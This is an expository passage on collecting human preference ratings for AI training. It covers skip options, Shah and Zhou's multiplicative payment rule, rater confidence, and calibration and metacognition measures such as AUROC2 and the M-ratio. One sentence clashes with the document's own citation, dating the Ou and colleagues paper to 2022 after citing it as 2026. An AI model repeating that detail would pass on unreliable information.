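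Letting raters skip changes who votes as well as which pairs get votes. In the survey by Elkjær and Wlezien, the best informed made up 36% of respondents but about 42% of those who gave an opinion on the estate tax when "don't know" was an option. A developer who wants expert judgement may welcome that shift, but it is a bias in a project meant to represent ordinary users.

Letting raters skip also doesn't remove those who are confidently wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 raters know that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, 30 are certain that it's fine, and 50 have no idea. If everyone must choose, the correct answer gets about 45% of the votes. If the 50 uncertain raters skip, it gets 40%. Removing pure guesses widens the leading answer's lead on average, whether or not that answer is right.

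### Paying raters to skip at the right time

Shah and Zhou (2014), in *Double or Nothing*, designed a payment rule that makes it worthwhile to skip only when unsure. The developer chooses a threshold $T$, the lowest confidence at which a rating is wanted, and mixes gold items with the others. After the session, the developer calculates the bonus from the gold items alone:

- A right answer multiplies the bonus by $1/T$.
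- A skip leaves it unchanged.
- A wrong answer reduces it to zero.

Suppose a rater thinks an answer has probability $p$ of being right, and the bonus is $b$ without this item. If the item turns out to be gold, skipping it leaves the bonus at $b$. Answering it gives $b/T$ with probability $p$ and nothing otherwise, for an average of $pb/T$, which is more than $b$ only if $p > T$. The rater can't tell which items are gold, so the same rule applies to every item.

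The reasoning also works for a whole session. If $b_0$ is the starting bonus and the rater's chances of being right on different items are independent, the expected bonus is

$$b_0 \prod_{i \text{ answered}} \frac{p_i}{T}$$

where the product covers the gold items that the rater answered. Each item with $p_i$ above $T$ multiplies the expected bonus by more than 1, and each item below $T$ multiplies it by less than 1. The rater therefore earns most on average by answering every item above the threshold and skipping the rest.

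In the example that gives the paper its name, $T$ is 0.5 and there are three gold items. The bonus starts at 10 cents and doubles with each right answer, up to 80 cents. A threshold of 0.5 does not work for a choice between two answers, because a rater can always pick the more likely one and be at least 50% sure. A pairwise project needs a higher threshold, such as 0.75, at which each right answer multiplies the bonus by 1.33.

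Losing everything for one mistake seems harsh, but Shah and Zhou prove that it follows from a much milder condition. They require only that someone who gets every attempted gold item wrong receives no bonus. The proof has three steps:

1. A rater whose confidence is exactly $T$ must earn the same on average by answering as by skipping. If $f$ is the bonus and the other items stay fixed, then $T f(\text{right}) + (1-T) f(\text{wrong}) = f(\text{skip})$.
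2. Take someone who gets one gold item wrong and skips the others. The bonus is zero by the condition. If this person now answers one of the skipped items, step 1 says that the bonuses for a right and a wrong answer must average zero. Neither can be negative, so both are zero. Repeating this for the other items shows that one wrong answer always cancels the bonus.
3. With $f(\text{wrong})$ equal to zero, step 1 becomes $f(\text{right}) = f(\text{skip})/T$, so each right answer must multiply the bonus by $1/T$.

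Without the condition, other rules also reward honest skipping. A developer could divide the maximum bonus equally among the gold items, and pay the full share for a right answer, a fraction $T$ of it for a skip and nothing for a wrong answer. With a maximum of 80 cents, three gold items and a threshold of 0.75, the average bonuses are:

| Rater | Adding up shares | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses on every pair | 40 cents | 10 cents |
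| Skips every pair | 60 cents | 34 cents |
| Rates every pair and is right 95% of the time | 76 cents | 69 cents |

Careless raters earn much less under the multiplicative rule, and good ones only slightly less. A rater who skips everything still earns 34 cents, and Shah and Zhou prove that no rule can avoid paying such a rater something. If skipping everything earned no bonus, an honest rater who was unsure about every item could expect to earn more by guessing on at least one.

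### Tests and limits of the payment rule

Shah and Zhou tried the rule on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Their nine tasks involved labeling images or recognizing text and speech, all with a definite right answer. Each task had three versions: a standard form that paid a fixed amount for each right answer, a form with a skip option and the new rule, and a form that also asked how sure workers were. Thirty-five workers completed each version of each task, for a total of 945 completed tasks.

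Workers who could skip made far fewer errors on the questions they attempted, as one would expect if they skipped the hard ones. The accuracy of the final labels is a fairer test. For the five multiple-choice tasks, the researchers repeatedly drew 3 to 11 workers and took a majority vote on each question, ignoring skips. In most cases, the skip version produced fewer wrong labels than the standard version, often half as many or fewer, and payments were similar or lower.

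The experiment changed both the form and the payment at once, so it can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Shah and Zhou call it preliminary and doubt that workers fully understood the rule after a few short tasks. They don't expect that moderately different payments would change the results much. The workers may have just responded to a warning not to guess, in which case a simpler payment rule might have worked as well.

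The theory also assumes that raters want to maximize their average bonus and don't mind risk. Shah and Zhou find this reasonable for workers who do dozens of small jobs a day, since good and bad luck even out. A longer session with more gold items is riskier. With ten gold items, a rater who is right 95% of the time and answers everything has a 40% chance of losing the whole bonus. Raters who dislike risk will skip too often. If a rater values money by its square root, so that four times the money is only twice as good, they will skip when their confidence is below 0.87 instead of the intended 0.75. Shah and Zhou extend the rule to raters with such preferences, but a developer would have to know those preferences to use it.

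Raters also need to judge accurately how likely they are to be right. Someone who feels 80% sure but is right only 60% of the time will answer when the threshold is 75%, and will lose money on average. The developer will also get wrong ratings that the rule was supposed to prevent.

The rule is hardest to apply to preferences, because it pays raters for matching a known answer. If the gold item asks which of two answers is more helpful, $p$ becomes the rater's estimate of the chance that the developer agrees with their choice. A rater who values brevity, working for a developer who values detail, would earn the most by skipping pairs where the two values conflict or by voting against their own preference. The remaining ratings would agree well with the gold items because the payment discouraged the rater from expressing disagreement.

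### Skip options in AI preference data

Preference learning has had skip options from early on. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots by asking people to compare short video clips. People could prefer one clip, call both equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left out the comparisons people couldn't make.

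In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters can choose "Neither response is valid". A rater has to judge both answers to choose this, so it differs from "don't know". But Wang and colleagues also remove these items, even if only one rater chose the option. Having more raters check a pair therefore makes it more likely to be removed. If each rater independently had a 5% chance of choosing the option, they would remove 14% of pairs with three raters and 23% of pairs with five.

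The rule keeps broken outputs out of the training data, but it may also remove prompts on which both models failed, and those are often the ones a developer most needs to improve on. Wang and colleagues discard pairs with large disagreements. When training reward models, they also exclude pairs whose average preference rounds to zero.

In *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) studied how the rest of the form affects the use of "I don't know". Their 360 participants judged either summaries of news articles or color corrections of photos, and the software used each round of judgements to propose new versions. Each participant used one of six interfaces, all with an "I don't know" option. The interfaces included a slider for single outputs, a pairwise comparison and several kinds of ranking. The team wrote the paper in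 2022.

When rating summaries, people who couldn't rank options equally used "I don't know" about six times as often as people who could (plausible range roughly 2 to 18 times). For photos, they used it about twice as often, but that difference could be due to chance. Some people who clicked "I don't know" about summaries probably thought two were equally good but couldn't say so. A separate tie button would make developers less likely to mistake these answers for a lack of knowledge.

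People can also express uncertainty by leaving a slider in the middle. Ou and colleagues found no significant difference between moving the slider to the midpoint and clicking "I don't know", and took this to support earlier research that treats the two as equivalent. The evidence is weak, because their Bayes factor of 0.638 means the data were only about 1.6 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. Even equal use wouldn't show that the two answers mean the same thing, since a rater may choose the midpoint for a mediocre summary and "I don't know" for a summary about an unfamiliar sport. Ou and colleagues themselves recommend separate options for indifference and for not knowing.

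Participants didn't find the "I don't know" option very useful. Their average agreement that it had helped them express themselves more precisely ranged from 22 to 47 out of 100 across the five interfaces that showed more than one output at a time. Most of the interfaces discarded "I don't know" answers, so giving one didn't improve the next round. Ou and colleagues suggest that future systems could use these answers to choose which outputs to show next, either avoiding similar ones or exploring them further.

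None of these experiments shows how a skip option affects a reward model or a chatbot's win rate. Every interface that Ou and colleagues compared had the option, Shah and Zhou used questions with definite answers and also changed the payment, and Elkjær and Wlezien asked about politics. A direct test would give a random half of the raters a skip button, pay both halves the same way, and train a reward model on each half's ratings. It would then compare the two models on pairs that experts have judged, with separate results for easy and hard pairs.

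Raters with the button could also give a best guess after each skip. If those guesses matched the experts' choices half the time, the button would have removed only answers that were no better than chance. Distinguishing a 55% match rate from 50% takes about 780 skipped ratings. If people skip as often as they did in the political survey, that means collecting about 5,200 ratings in total.

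## What raters report when they state their confidence

A skip button only reveals a rater's doubt when the doubt is strong enough to make them skip. Someone who is 55% sure and someone who is 99% sure may both choose answer A, and their votes look the same. Some projects therefore ask raters how sure they are, either as a percentage or on a scale from "guess" to "certain".

Rater confidence is a rater's statement of how likely their rating is to be right. If the item has an answer key, "right" means matching it. Otherwise, raters have to decide for themselves what "right" means. Someone who is "70% sure that A is more helpful" may mean that they would probably still choose A after an hour's research, or that an expert would probably choose it. Developers who want comparable answers need to tell raters which meaning to use.

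### What confidence is not

Preference strength is how much better the rater finds one answer than the other. Suppose two answers to the warfarin question are identical except for a typo in B. A rater can be certain that A is better, but only slightly. Now suppose one answer recommends a dangerous dose of paracetamol, and the rater only half remembers the limit. One answer is far better than the other, but the rater is only 60% sure which.

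A rater's confidence is distinct from the ambiguity of the item being rated. Whether ibuprofen is risky with warfarin has a clear answer, but a rater without medical training may be unsure of it. A doctor may know exactly which patients can safely wait until morning for care, but be unable to tell from an ambiguous prompt whether the patient it describes is one of them.

Raters can also be sure of an answer without expecting others to agree. A pharmacist may be certain that the long answer is unsafe but expect most raters to prefer it because it looks thorough. Another rater may not know which answer is safer but feel sure that nearly everyone will pick the long one.

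### Scales that mix two questions

Many rating scales combine confidence with preference strength. Raters who compared answers for Meta's Llama 2 model in 2023 could call their choice significantly better, better, slightly better, or "negligibly better / unsure". The typo pair and the paracetamol pair could both get that last rating. A developer should keep the label on the first pair and send the second to a pharmacist, but can't tell from the ratings which pair is which.

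A scale from −3 to +3 has the same problem even without the word "unsure". If a rater thinks there is a 60% chance that A is three grades better and a 40% chance that B is, the average is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6. If they report that average, they will round it to "slightly better", even though they are sure the difference is large.

A confidence scale can also turn into a measure of preference strength. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, asked people which of two short stories was closer to a third in theme, events and outcome, and how confident they were from 1 to 5. The instructions told raters to report how sure they were of their choice, but the definitions of the levels describe the size of the difference. At level 1 both stories are equally similar to the third, and at levels 4 and 5 one is "clearly and distinctly more similar". A rater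 who is certain that one story is slightly closer has no suitable level to choose. Levels 4 and 5 also share a definition, so raters must decide for themselves how the two differ.

Asking two questions, "How much better is it?" and "How sure are you?", avoids these problems but takes raters longer.

### What makes a rater feel sure

Raters can't observe their own chance of being right, so they estimate it from clues. The most useful clue is evidence, such as a pharmacist's memory of how two drugs interact. Raters may also feel more confident because the text is easy to read, the answer comes to mind quickly, or the topic is familiar.

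These other clues often help, but they can mislead. In experiments published in 1993, the psychologists Colleen Kelley and Stephen Lindsay had people read a list of words before answering general knowledge questions. Some of the words were correct answers, and others were plausible wrong ones. People gave answers faster and more confidently when they had read them beforehand, even when the answers were wrong. Similarly, a rater who has just read ten chatbot answers that all recommend ibuprofen may feel surer that it is a good choice, without having learned anything about warfarin.

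Speed can also mislead raters. Someone who reads only half of each answer may take the lack of effort as a sign that the choice was obvious.

### Why confidence follows the majority

The psychologist Asher Koriat proposed that people base their confidence on how well their own reasons agree. In his 2012 self-consistency model, someone choosing between two options thinks of a handful of considerations, picks the option that most of them favor, and feels surer the larger that majority is. People with similar experience draw on much the same considerations, so they are more confident when they choose the option that most others choose.

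Suppose each consideration favors answer A with probability 0.7, and every rater thinks of five. About 84% of raters choose A. The table groups raters by how many of their considerations support their choice, which in this model determines their confidence:

| Considerations behind the choice | Share of raters | Correct if A is right | Correct if B is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 44% | 70% | 30% |
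| 4 of 5 | 39% | 93% | 7% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 99% | 1% |

The most confident raters are the most accurate when the majority is right and the least accurate when it is wrong. The majority could be wrong on the warfarin question if most of what comes to raters' minds favors the long, unsafe answer. Giving more weight to confident votes would then make the result worse.

In a dataset that contains both kinds of item, higher confidence can still go with higher accuracy overall. If the majority is wrong on 20% of items, accuracy in this example rises with confidence from 62% to 76% and then 79%, even though the most confident raters are almost always wrong on those items.

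In experiments with general knowledge questions, Koriat found that when most people got a question wrong, those who gave the wrong answer were more confident than those who gave the right one. Confidence also followed the popular choice when people compared the lengths of lines and when they stated personal preferences, which have no correct answer. High confidence in a preference may therefore show that the choice is popular, or that the rater would make it again, without showing that it is the better one.

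The model relies on raters drawing on the same considerations, and specialists may draw on different ones. A pharmacist who knows about the interaction has strong reasons to reject ibuprofen and can be rightly confident even when outnumbered. A developer can check for this by comparing experts' confidence with that of other raters on the same items.

Asking raters how others will answer can also help. In 2017, Dražen Prelec and two colleagues proposed selecting the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose 20 of 100 raters choose the safe answer and expect 30% of people to do the same, while the other 80 expect only 5% to choose it. The average prediction is 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%. The safe answer actually gets 20%, so this method selects it even though it lost the vote. Confidence ratings alone would not be enough to identify the right answer, because the raters who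 know it may be no surer than the rest.

### Accuracy and agreement by confidence level

Three studies from 2026 recorded people's confidence alongside their judgements. *Typological Feature Prediction with Large Language Models* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest result. Five student volunteers predicted whether languages have certain features, such as fricatives (sounds like "f" and "s"). For each of 180 items, they saw evidence from related and neighboring languages, answered yes or no, and marked their confidence as low, medium or high. The language model Llama 3.1 70B did the same task with the same evidence.

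| Confidence | Students: share of answers | Students: correct | Llama: share of answers | Llama: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 13% | 79% | 16% | 64% |
| Medium | 26% | 96% | 44% | 96% |
| High | 61% | 99.7% | 41% | 100% |

The students made roughly 35 mistakes, about 25 of them in answers they had marked as low-confidence. Checking only those answers, 13% of the total, would have caught most of the mistakes.

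The evidence usually pointed to the right answer, and the students were right about 96% of the time. Koriat's model predicts that confidence will track accuracy when the majority is nearly always right. Very few items misled most of the students, so the study can't show how confidence behaves on such items. The 900 answers also came from only five people judging the same 180 items, so one hard item could produce several unsure or wrong answers.

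The students were also asked for their confidence only in the first stage, which didn't involve rating AI output. In the second stage, they judged whether Llama's explanations contradicted the evidence, and agreement was much lower, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for several raters) of 0.42 compared with 0.89 in the first. Confidence might be most useful on tasks like the second, but there is no reason to assume that it would track accuracy as well there as it did in the first.

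Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, collected confidence ratings on a task closer to ordinary AI evaluation. Six people compared 150 pairs of conversations between an AI customer service agent and a simulated customer, with three people judging each pair. Depending on the pair, they chose the conversation in which the agent was friendlier, communicated more clearly or resolved the problem better. They marked each choice as a guess (0), leaning (1) or certain (2).

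Krippendorff's alpha was 0.545 on the 41 pairs where all three people were certain and 0.270 on the other 109. By the paper's counts, two people who judged the same pair agreed 78% of the time when both were certain (137 of 176 comparisons) and 61% of the time otherwise (167 of 274). The gap was still about 16 percentage points within each of the two panels of three, so it did not arise only because one panel was certain more often and also agreed more often.

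Raters agreed more often when they were more confident, but two raters who were both certain still contradicted each other more than one time in five. All six raters worked at the researchers' company and had experience with AI agents or computer science research, so other raters might use the scale differently.

The conversations had no answer key, but the researchers had instructed the agent to perform better in one conversation of each pair. An AI judge then rejected pairs in which it judged the other conversation better. The human majority agreed with the intended order on 84% of the 114 pairs that the judge kept, but on only 39% of the 36 it rejected. Average confidence was 1.49 out of 2 in both groups, so it did not distinguish the rejected pairs from the rest. An agent doesn't always follow its instructions, so the human raters may have been right on the rejected pairs.

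Chang and colleagues use raters' average confidence to measure how hard a pair is to judge. This works only if raters use the scale in similar ways, because someone who marks everything as certain makes every pair they rate look easier.

The story study by D K and Hatzel provides less evidence about human confidence because its breakdown by confidence compares people with OpenAI's GPT-5. Two people judged each of 100 sets of three stories and agreed on 86%. GPT-5 judged the same sets and stated its own confidence. On the 69 sets where it reported a confidence of 5, it agreed with people 92.8% of the time, and 97.0% of the time with those who also reported 5. The overall figures imply that it agreed with people about 55% of the time on the other 31 sets.

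When GPT-5 reported a confidence of 4, it agreed with unsure people more often than with confident ones. Only 62 human judgements cover all the combinations below GPT-5's top confidence level, which is too few to tell whether this is a real reversal. The paper also gives an agreement figure for people who reported a confidence of 1, although it states that nobody did. The scale defines high confidence as a clear difference between the stories, so the results may mean only that people and GPT-5 agree more when the difference is larger.

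Item difficulty could explain much of the pattern in all three studies, because raters are both more confident and more often correct on easy items. A stronger test would compare raters on the same item and check whether the more confident ones are right more often.

### How wording affects error detection

An output can influence how a rater judges it. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) told language models to write some answers in an authoritative, persuasive tone and others in a cautious, uncertain one. Crowd workers marked the errors they found. Changing the tone can also change how many errors a model makes, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

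Crowd workers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was wider for assertive answers and narrower for cautious ones. The same was true of errors where the answer misrepresented information in the request. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers written without special instructions, but the crowd workers found more. The researchers suggest the cautious answers had fewer errors because they were shorter and made fewer claims.

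The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are not a neutral standard. They measured only whether crowd workers marked an error, not how sure the workers were. A worker who missed an error in an assertive answer might have been certain the answer was correct, or might have had doubts but no way to report them. The study therefore shows that tone affects error detection, but not that it makes raters overconfident.

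Chang and colleagues cite later work in which small language models acting as judges were also swayed by assertive wording. This suggests that replacing people with AI judges may not remove the problem, but the later work doesn't test whether the original result holds for people.

Raters are influenced by more than wording. In another part of their study, Hosking and colleagues showed people answers that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these answers as irrelevant, but also reported more factual errors in them, even though the instructions said to judge facts independently of the prompt. A poor first impression apparently affected the rest of their judgement.

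### Growing more confident in a wrong answer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies that measured the accuracy and confidence of people checking an AI's answers. In the first, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they stated a probability for their answer, discussed the question with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and then stated a new probability. The model answered three of the four questions correctly.

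Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Their confidence in the model's answer rose even when it was wrong, by an average of 0.80 in log-odds, compared with 1.51 when it was right. Someone who started at 50% would end up 69% sure of a wrong answer or 82% sure of a right one.

In the second study, 106 freelancers had much more time, each answering 48 questions on the same subjects over several weeks. For each question, they stated a probability, read an answer from GPT-4, stated a new probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. Recchia and colleagues told them that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and it was right on 75% of questions. Half of the freelancers also received AI-written suggestions for what to research.

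After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. The suggestions didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Ten other freelancers who did the research without AI help were also right 73% of the time.

The researchers attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor information that supports existing beliefs. Careful checking can also make someone surer of a wrong answer, because wrong answers contain many true statements. Suppose a claim checks out in 95% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. Someone who is 75% sure of the answer should become 78% sure if the claim checks out, but only 43% sure if it doesn't.

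But this can't explain why confidence rises on average across many wrong answers. In the example, four out of five checks of a wrong answer raise confidence slightly, but the fifth lowers it so much that the average change in log-odds is negative. The freelancers must have missed the claims that revealed the error, given too much weight to the true ones, or found misleading sources. Only the first two would fit confirmation bias, and they can't be fully separated from the third in this study. An experiment could separate them by having some people research each question before they see the AI's answer.

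The result means that when raters can search the web, extra checking and higher confidence don't guarantee a better rating. Showing raters arguments for both answers may help. In the first study, half of the participants read AI-written arguments for each answer before talking to the model. Their log-odds for the model's answer then rose by 1.07, compared with 1.60 for the other participants. Those who read the arguments were also right more often when the model was wrong, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. Overall accuracy didn't improve significantly, because the model was right on most questions and trusting it was then the better choice.

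## Measuring how well confidence tracks correctness

A developer who collects confidence ratings needs to check whether they help to find mistakes. Suppose two raters each judge 100 pairs of chatbot answers with a known better answer, and each is right on 80 of them. Rater 1 says "80% sure" every time. Rater 2 uses two levels:

| Rater 2's confidence | Ratings | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
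| 100% | 60 | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| 90% | 40 | 26 | 14 | 65% |

Rater 1 has perfect calibration, meaning that their stated confidence matches the share of their ratings that are correct. But Rater 1 has no metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well a rater's confidence separates correct ratings from incorrect ones, so their confidence doesn't help a developer find their 20 mistakes. Rater 2 is overconfident at both confidence levels but has some metacognitive sensitivity, because a developer who rechecks Rater 2's 40 less confident ratings will find 14 of the 20 mistakes.

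Poor calibration is the easier fault to fix. The developer can read Rater 2's "100%" as 90% and "90%" as 65%, but can't learn anything from 100 identical statements. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) makes the same point about AI systems. Developers can often correct a model's calibration afterwards, but they usually have to change the model or its training to improve its sensitivity.

### Three scores

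Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a rater gives $n_b$ of $n$ ratings at confidence level $b$, with stated confidence $c_b$ and a share $a_b$ correct, then

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert c_b - a_b \rvert$$

Rater 1 scores 0, and Rater 2 scores 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.16. Some researchers instead take the square root of the average squared gap. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* (Mamassian and de Gardelle, 2025) mentions this version, which gives Rater 2 a score of 0.18 because it puts more weight on large gaps. Both versions are noisy in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated rater says "80%" on 20 items, the share correct will differ from 80% by about seven percentage points on average.

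The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome. With $o_i$ = 1 for a right rating and 0 for a wrong one,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. Rater 1 scores 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Rater 2 scores slightly worse, at 0.176, despite being more useful. The score can be split into parts that show why:

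$$\underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(c_b-a_b)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(a_b-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $\bar a$ is the rater's overall accuracy. Resolution, which is how much accuracy differs between confidence levels, improves Rater 2's Brier score by 0.015, but miscalibration worsens it by 0.031. A rater who thinks the chance of being right is $p$ gets the best expected score by reporting exactly $p$.

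The third score ignores calibration and measures only sensitivity. For a given cut-off, the type 2 hit rate is the share of right ratings with confidence above it, and the type 2 false alarm rate is the share of wrong ratings above it. ("Type 1" refers to the rating itself and "type 2" to the confidence in it.) Plotting one rate against the other for every cut-off gives the type 2 ROC curve. The area under it, AUROC2, is the chance that a randomly chosen right rating has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. With only two confidence levels,

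$$\text{AUROC2} = \frac{1 + H_2 - F_2}{2}$$

Rater 2's hit rate $H_2$ is 54/80 = 0.675 and false alarm rate $F_2$ is 6/20 = 0.30, so Rater 2's AUROC2 is 0.69. Rater 1's AUROC2 is 0.50, the value when confidence does not help distinguish correct ratings from incorrect ones.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 2 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.160 | 0.176 | 0.145 |
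| AUROC2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The correction in the last column was made and tested on the same 100 ratings, which makes it look better than it is. A developer should test it on new ratings.

### Separating skill from severity

AUROC2's weakness is that it depends on how good the rater is at the task. Signal detection theory offers a way to correct for this.

Suppose a rater sees one answer at a time and flags those that seem unsafe. The theory assumes that each answer gives the rater an impression of danger, and that these impressions follow one bell curve for safe answers and another, further along the scale, for unsafe ones. The rater flags an answer if the impression exceeds a personal cut-off. The distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations, is called $d'$ ("d-prime"):

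$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The cut-off is $-\frac{1}{2}[z(H)+z(F)]$, where $H$ is the share of unsafe answers the rater flags, $F$ is the share of safe answers the rater flags, and $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that $z(0.50) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1.

| Rater | Flags unsafe answers | Flags safe answers | $d'$ | Cut-off | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0 | 69% |
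| Cautious | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | −0.5 | 67% |

The two raters are equally good at telling safe answers from unsafe ones. The cautious one has a lower cut-off, which is the same kind of difference as rater severity.

The accuracy that corresponds to a given $d'$ depends on the design of the task. When raters judge single answers with a balanced cut-off, they are right with probability $\Phi(d'/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. In a pairwise comparison, they can compare two impressions. The difference between the impressions averages $d'$ but has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$, so they are right with probability $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$:

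| $d'$ | Single answers | Pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 69% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 77% | 86% |
| 2.0 | 84% | 92% |

Researchers also apply the formula for single answers to pairs, treating "left is better" and "right is better" as the two kinds of item. An accuracy of 76% then gives a $d'$ of 1.4 instead of 1.0, so a $d'$ means little unless the reader knows which formula was used.

### Meta-d' and metacognitive efficiency

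In this theory, an ideal observer bases confidence on the same impression as the choice, and is more confident the further that impression lies from the cut-off. Even this observer can't tell which guesses will turn out right, so its AUROC2 is only 0.66 on a task with a $d'$ of 1, and 0.80 on an easier task with a $d'$ of 2. AUROC2 would therefore differ between raters given hard items and raters given easy ones, even if all of them used their impressions perfectly.

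Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a solution in 2012. Their measure, meta-$d'$, is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need to produce the rater's confidence data. Take a rater who judges single answers, is right 77% of the time, and can call each rating "sure" or "unsure":

1. The rater's choices give a $d'$ of 1.5.
2. The rater is sure of 43% of the right ratings and 23% of the wrong ones.
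3. An ideal observer with a $d'$ of 1.5 who was sure of 43% of the right ratings would be sure of only 12% of the wrong ones. The rater's confidence is therefore less informative than it could be.
4. An ideal observer with a $d'$ of 0.9 could produce the rates of 43% and 23%, so the rater's meta-$d'$ is 0.9.
5. Dividing meta-$d'$ by $d'$ gives 0.9 / 1.5 = 0.6.

This ratio, the M-ratio, is the usual measure of metacognitive efficiency, which is how well confidence separates correct from incorrect ratings relative to what the rater's accuracy would allow. An M-ratio of 1 means that the rater's confidence tracks correctness as well as an ideal observer's would, and 0 means that confidence is unrelated to correctness. With more than two confidence levels, software finds the meta-$d'$ that best fits all the rates together.

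Some researchers subtract $d'$ from meta-$d'$ instead of dividing meta-$d'$ by $d'$. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, explains why this fails. Raters who state their confidence at random have a meta-$d'$ of 0, however good they are at the task. If one such rater has a $d'$ of 1 and another has a $d'$ of 2, their confidence is equally useless and the ratio is 0 for both, but the difference is −1 for the first and −2 for the second.

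### Dependence on the task

The M-ratio removes most, but not all, of the effect of task difficulty. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared 17 measures on six large datasets in which people made simple visual judgments, such as which of two boxes held more dots. All 17 fell when Rahnev artificially lowered confidence in some right answers and raised it in some wrong ones, so they are all sensitive to how well confidence tracks correctness. From the hardest to the easiest version of a task, meta-$d'$ rose by 2.5 standard deviations and AUROC2 by 2.3. The M-ratio fell by only 0.2, and the subtracted version by 0.6.

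Guggenmos found a similar pattern in a database of 145 confidence studies. The M-ratio fell by about 0.08 for each additional unit of $d'$. In simulations of people whose confidence was partly random, the M-ratio also dropped toward zero as accuracy approached chance. Estimates also become unstable near chance, because the formula divides by a $d'$ close to zero. Rahnev recommends a $d'$ above 1 for this reason, and Guggenmos recommends tasks that people get right about 80% of the time.

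Very high accuracy causes the opposite problem, because there are too few mistakes to analyze. Rahnev excluded anyone who was right more than 95% of the time. This matters for AI ratings because gold items usually have to be easy. A rater who gets 47 of 50 gold items right has made three mistakes, and each one changes the type 2 false alarm rate by 33 percentage points.

Mixing easy and hard items also inflates the scores. Suppose a rater is right on 95% of easy pairs and 55% of hard ones, and says "sure" on every easy pair and "unsure" on every hard one. Confidence is constant within each group, so AUROC2 is 0.50 for each, but pooling equal numbers of both raises it to 0.77. A developer who wants to find doubtful ratings can still use this rater's confidence, since it identifies the hard pairs. But the score is not evidence that the rater can tell a right judgment from a wrong one on pairs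 of equal difficulty. It would also make a second rater who saw only hard pairs look unfairly worse.

The reported results give an AUROC2 of about 0.87 for the students who predicted features of languages, and some of that may come from the same mixing.

### Ratings needed and reliability

Researchers check the reliability of these measures in two ways. Split-half reliability is the correlation between scores from two halves of the same person's ratings. Test-retest reliability compares scores from different days. Rahnev reports both, although the test-retest figures come from a single dataset of 70 people who each worked on six days:

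| Ratings per score | Split-half, average of 17 measures | Test-retest, M-ratio | Test-retest, confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.65 |
| 400 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.75 |

The confidence gap is a rater's average confidence when right minus their average confidence when wrong. It is more stable than the M-ratio, but perhaps only because it also reflects skill at the task, which is itself stable. With 400 ratings, $d'$, a measure of that skill, had a test-retest reliability of 0.84.

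The values in the split-half column look too high. By the Spearman-Brown formula, a reliability of 0.42 with 50 ratings should rise to about 0.60 with 100, but the column gives 0.86. Guggenmos found lower values for the M-ratio across many studies: at most 0.6 with fewer than 400 ratings per half, about 0.7 with 400 to 600, and about 0.85 with 600 to 800. Guggenmos calls this test-retest reliability, but Rahnev points out that it compares halves of the same data. Rahnev attributes the lower values to studies that mixed different conditions. Rating projects also mix conditions, so Guggenmos's figures are probably the better guide for them.

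Rahnev recommends at least 100 ratings per person to compare conditions within the same people, and ideally 400 to compare people with each other. Each rated item needs a known right answer. At 45 seconds per item, the pace of the physicians in *MedSonor*, 400 such items would take each rater five hours.

Even then, a developer shouldn't rely much on one rater's M-ratio. Hainguerlot, Vergnaud and de Gardelle (2018), in *Metacognitive ability predicts learning cue-stimulus associations in the absence of external feedback*, measured the M-ratio of 65 people from 512 judgments each and found an average of 0.87 and a standard deviation of 0.42. If the test-retest reliability of 0.42 held for them, someone who scored 1.29 on one day, one standard deviation above the average, could expect to score about 1.05 on another. A developer who chose raters by M-ratio would therefore partly be selecting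 people who happened to score well that day.

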